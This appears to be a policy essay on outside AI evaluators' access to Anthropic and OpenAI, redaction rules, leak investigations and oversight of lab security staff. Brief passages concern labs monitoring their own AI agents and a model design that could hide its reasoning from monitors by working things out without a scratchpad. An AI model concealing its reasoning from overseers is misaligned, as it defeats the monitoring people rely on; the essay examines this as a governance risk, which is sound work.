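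Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may dispute those redactions publicly as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators get less, and those on the lowest of three planned tiers, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

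Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cited TechCrunch. Employees can therefore assume that a conversation with METR is allowed unless it involves an excluded subject.

Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But Anthropic selected METR and could presumably stop inviting it, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiner or end the examination.

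OpenAI's earlier pilot with METR and Redwood Research, from 21 July to 11 August, tested how well the company monitored its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that each group sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied the two on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. They wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. They had no independent right to tell readers what it had removed.

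METR had better terms for its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach that same summer. Its published report, whose opening appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), included a statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. Readers of that report therefore know roughly how much the redactions matter, unlike readers of the pilot's summary. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

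By November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, the terms were more detailed but still not uniform. thezvi quotes Apollo Research's terms, which allow it to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

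| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 or later |
| Evaluators | Six | Two | Six |
| Length | No end date reported | Three weeks | Four months |
| Contact with staff | Staff encouraged to share, with listed exceptions | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Challenge to redactions | Public | None independently | Can explain their effect |

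The requirement for confirmation protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks. But an employee's warning that no document supports can appear in a public report only with the company's help. Mother Jones pointed out that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak with and pre-approves the researchers Transluce can consult. Employees with bad news may therefore never be included.

### Would these rules have settled the October dispute?

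An instruction like Anthropic's would have helped Korbak. OpenAI objected to his "unsanctioned channels", and the instruction would at least have established that he was supposed to talk to METR freely. But the public accounts of Anthropic's deal do not mention messaging apps, and Korbak used Signal even though he already had an approved channel in OpenAI's Slack. To settle his case, a rule would need to name the permitted apps and specify whether an employee may speak to an evaluator where the company cannot monitor the conversation.

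NDTV reported that METR proposed private staff interviews the day before Anthropic's announcement. Such interviews would openly give staff the privacy they need and remove the best excuse for using disappearing messages. A security chief could object that an employee might use a private interview to pass on secrets. The evaluator can reduce this danger by keeping its notes confidential and refusing to hear about excluded subjects, but the company then has to trust the evaluator's security. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key to public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

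Balesni's case is harder. His talks with Greenblatt about which designs companies should avoid weren't part of METR's inquiry, so an agreement with METR might not have covered them. A ban on sharing architectures would have given him reason to be careful, but he says he had already removed the secrets. The two sides would still have disagreed about whether the remaining text described a design or only warned of a danger.

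The ban on sharing architectures also creates a safety problem, because an evaluator who isn't allowed to know about a new design could miss that it hides the model's reasoning. METR can state publicly that something was withheld, but this doesn't tell readers what it was. A lab could tell evaluators how a design affects monitoring, for example how much more a model can now work out without using its scratchpad, while keeping the method secret. Employees who are unsure whether they can share a particular detail could ask a named official, who would answer in writing within a day or two.

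Wang's dismissal concerned an executive's email, so none of these rules would have affected it. They would not have identified The Information's source either.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, recommended that a company appoint an internal liaison to help outside reviewers. Korbak had roughly that job during the Hugging Face inquiry. A liaison has to tell outsiders more than other employees do, often quickly and under unclear rules, so the liaison is an obvious suspect when something leaks. A lab should therefore put the liaison's authority in writing on the first day.

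### Whom the security investigators answer to

If investigators answer to the chief executive, the board knows whom to hold responsible for what they do. But the investigators then have a strong reason to please the chief executive, and may not question an order as doubtful as Staley's at Barclays.

Investigators who answered to no one would be worse. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, until his death in 1972. His files on politicians and activists made him hard to remove. Congress later limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. A lab's security chief has less power, but may read the staff's messages and know what is on their phones. HP's investigators obtained the phone records of the directors who were supposed to oversee them.

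A workable compromise is to divide supervision of the security staff between an executive and a committee of independent directors. The executive directs daily work, such as guarding model weights and following up alerts. The committee receives a regular list of investigations, and hears immediately about any that involve a senior manager or an employee who has raised a concern. The chief executive can't dismiss the head of investigations or cut the budget without the committee's consent. The committee can't start an investigation itself, which would make it harder for a faction of directors to use the security staff against another faction.

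Internal auditors could check whether these procedures work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes a common three-line model of corporate control. Product teams manage their own risks, specialists such as compliance staff support and challenge them, and internal auditors examine the work of both. The auditors are independent of senior management and report to the board. Schuett suggests they could also receive whistleblowers' reports.

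Internal auditors could review a sample of closed leak investigations each year to check who opened them, what evidence justified each search, and whether the penalties were consistent. They could also verify the published totals. They should not investigate leaks themselves, because they would then be auditing their own work. Schuett warns that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors skilled enough to notice problems.

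Outside reviewers are harder for a lab to influence. Homewood and colleagues list accounting firms, law firms and AI evaluators as possible reviewers of a lab's compliance with its safety framework, and note that employees may tell reviewers things they have kept from senior managers. Leak investigations could likewise have a lawyer judge the procedure and a technical expert judge whether the information was really secret. METR could not have served as the expert in October 2026, because Korbak's dealings with METR were part of the dispute.

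Reviewers also create risks. Homewood and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. They recommend logging which files reviewers open. They also warn that employees may censor themselves, which seems especially likely after colleagues have lost their jobs for talking to outsiders.

All these arrangements depend on a board that is willing to act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't affect a company's decisions, and the same applies to a review of a dismissal. The people responsible for oversight can also change quickly. During OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, an investigator who reported to the directors would have had to guess whose instructions would still apply the following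 week.

Misuse can also start with a divided board. The chair of HP's board already knew about the company's leak inquiry, which targeted another director, so requiring investigators to report to the board would have changed nothing. A company in that position needs a reviewer whom neither side controls, such as a retired judge whom both accept.

Even if its board is weak, a lab could protect employees by promising in advance that anyone dismissed after raising a safety concern can take the case to a neutral arbitrator at the lab's expense. The arbitrator would see the confidential evidence and publish a redacted decision. The lab would lose some control over personnel matters and would sometimes have to pay or reinstate a person it no longer trusts. In return, it could cite a finding that did not come from its own managers.
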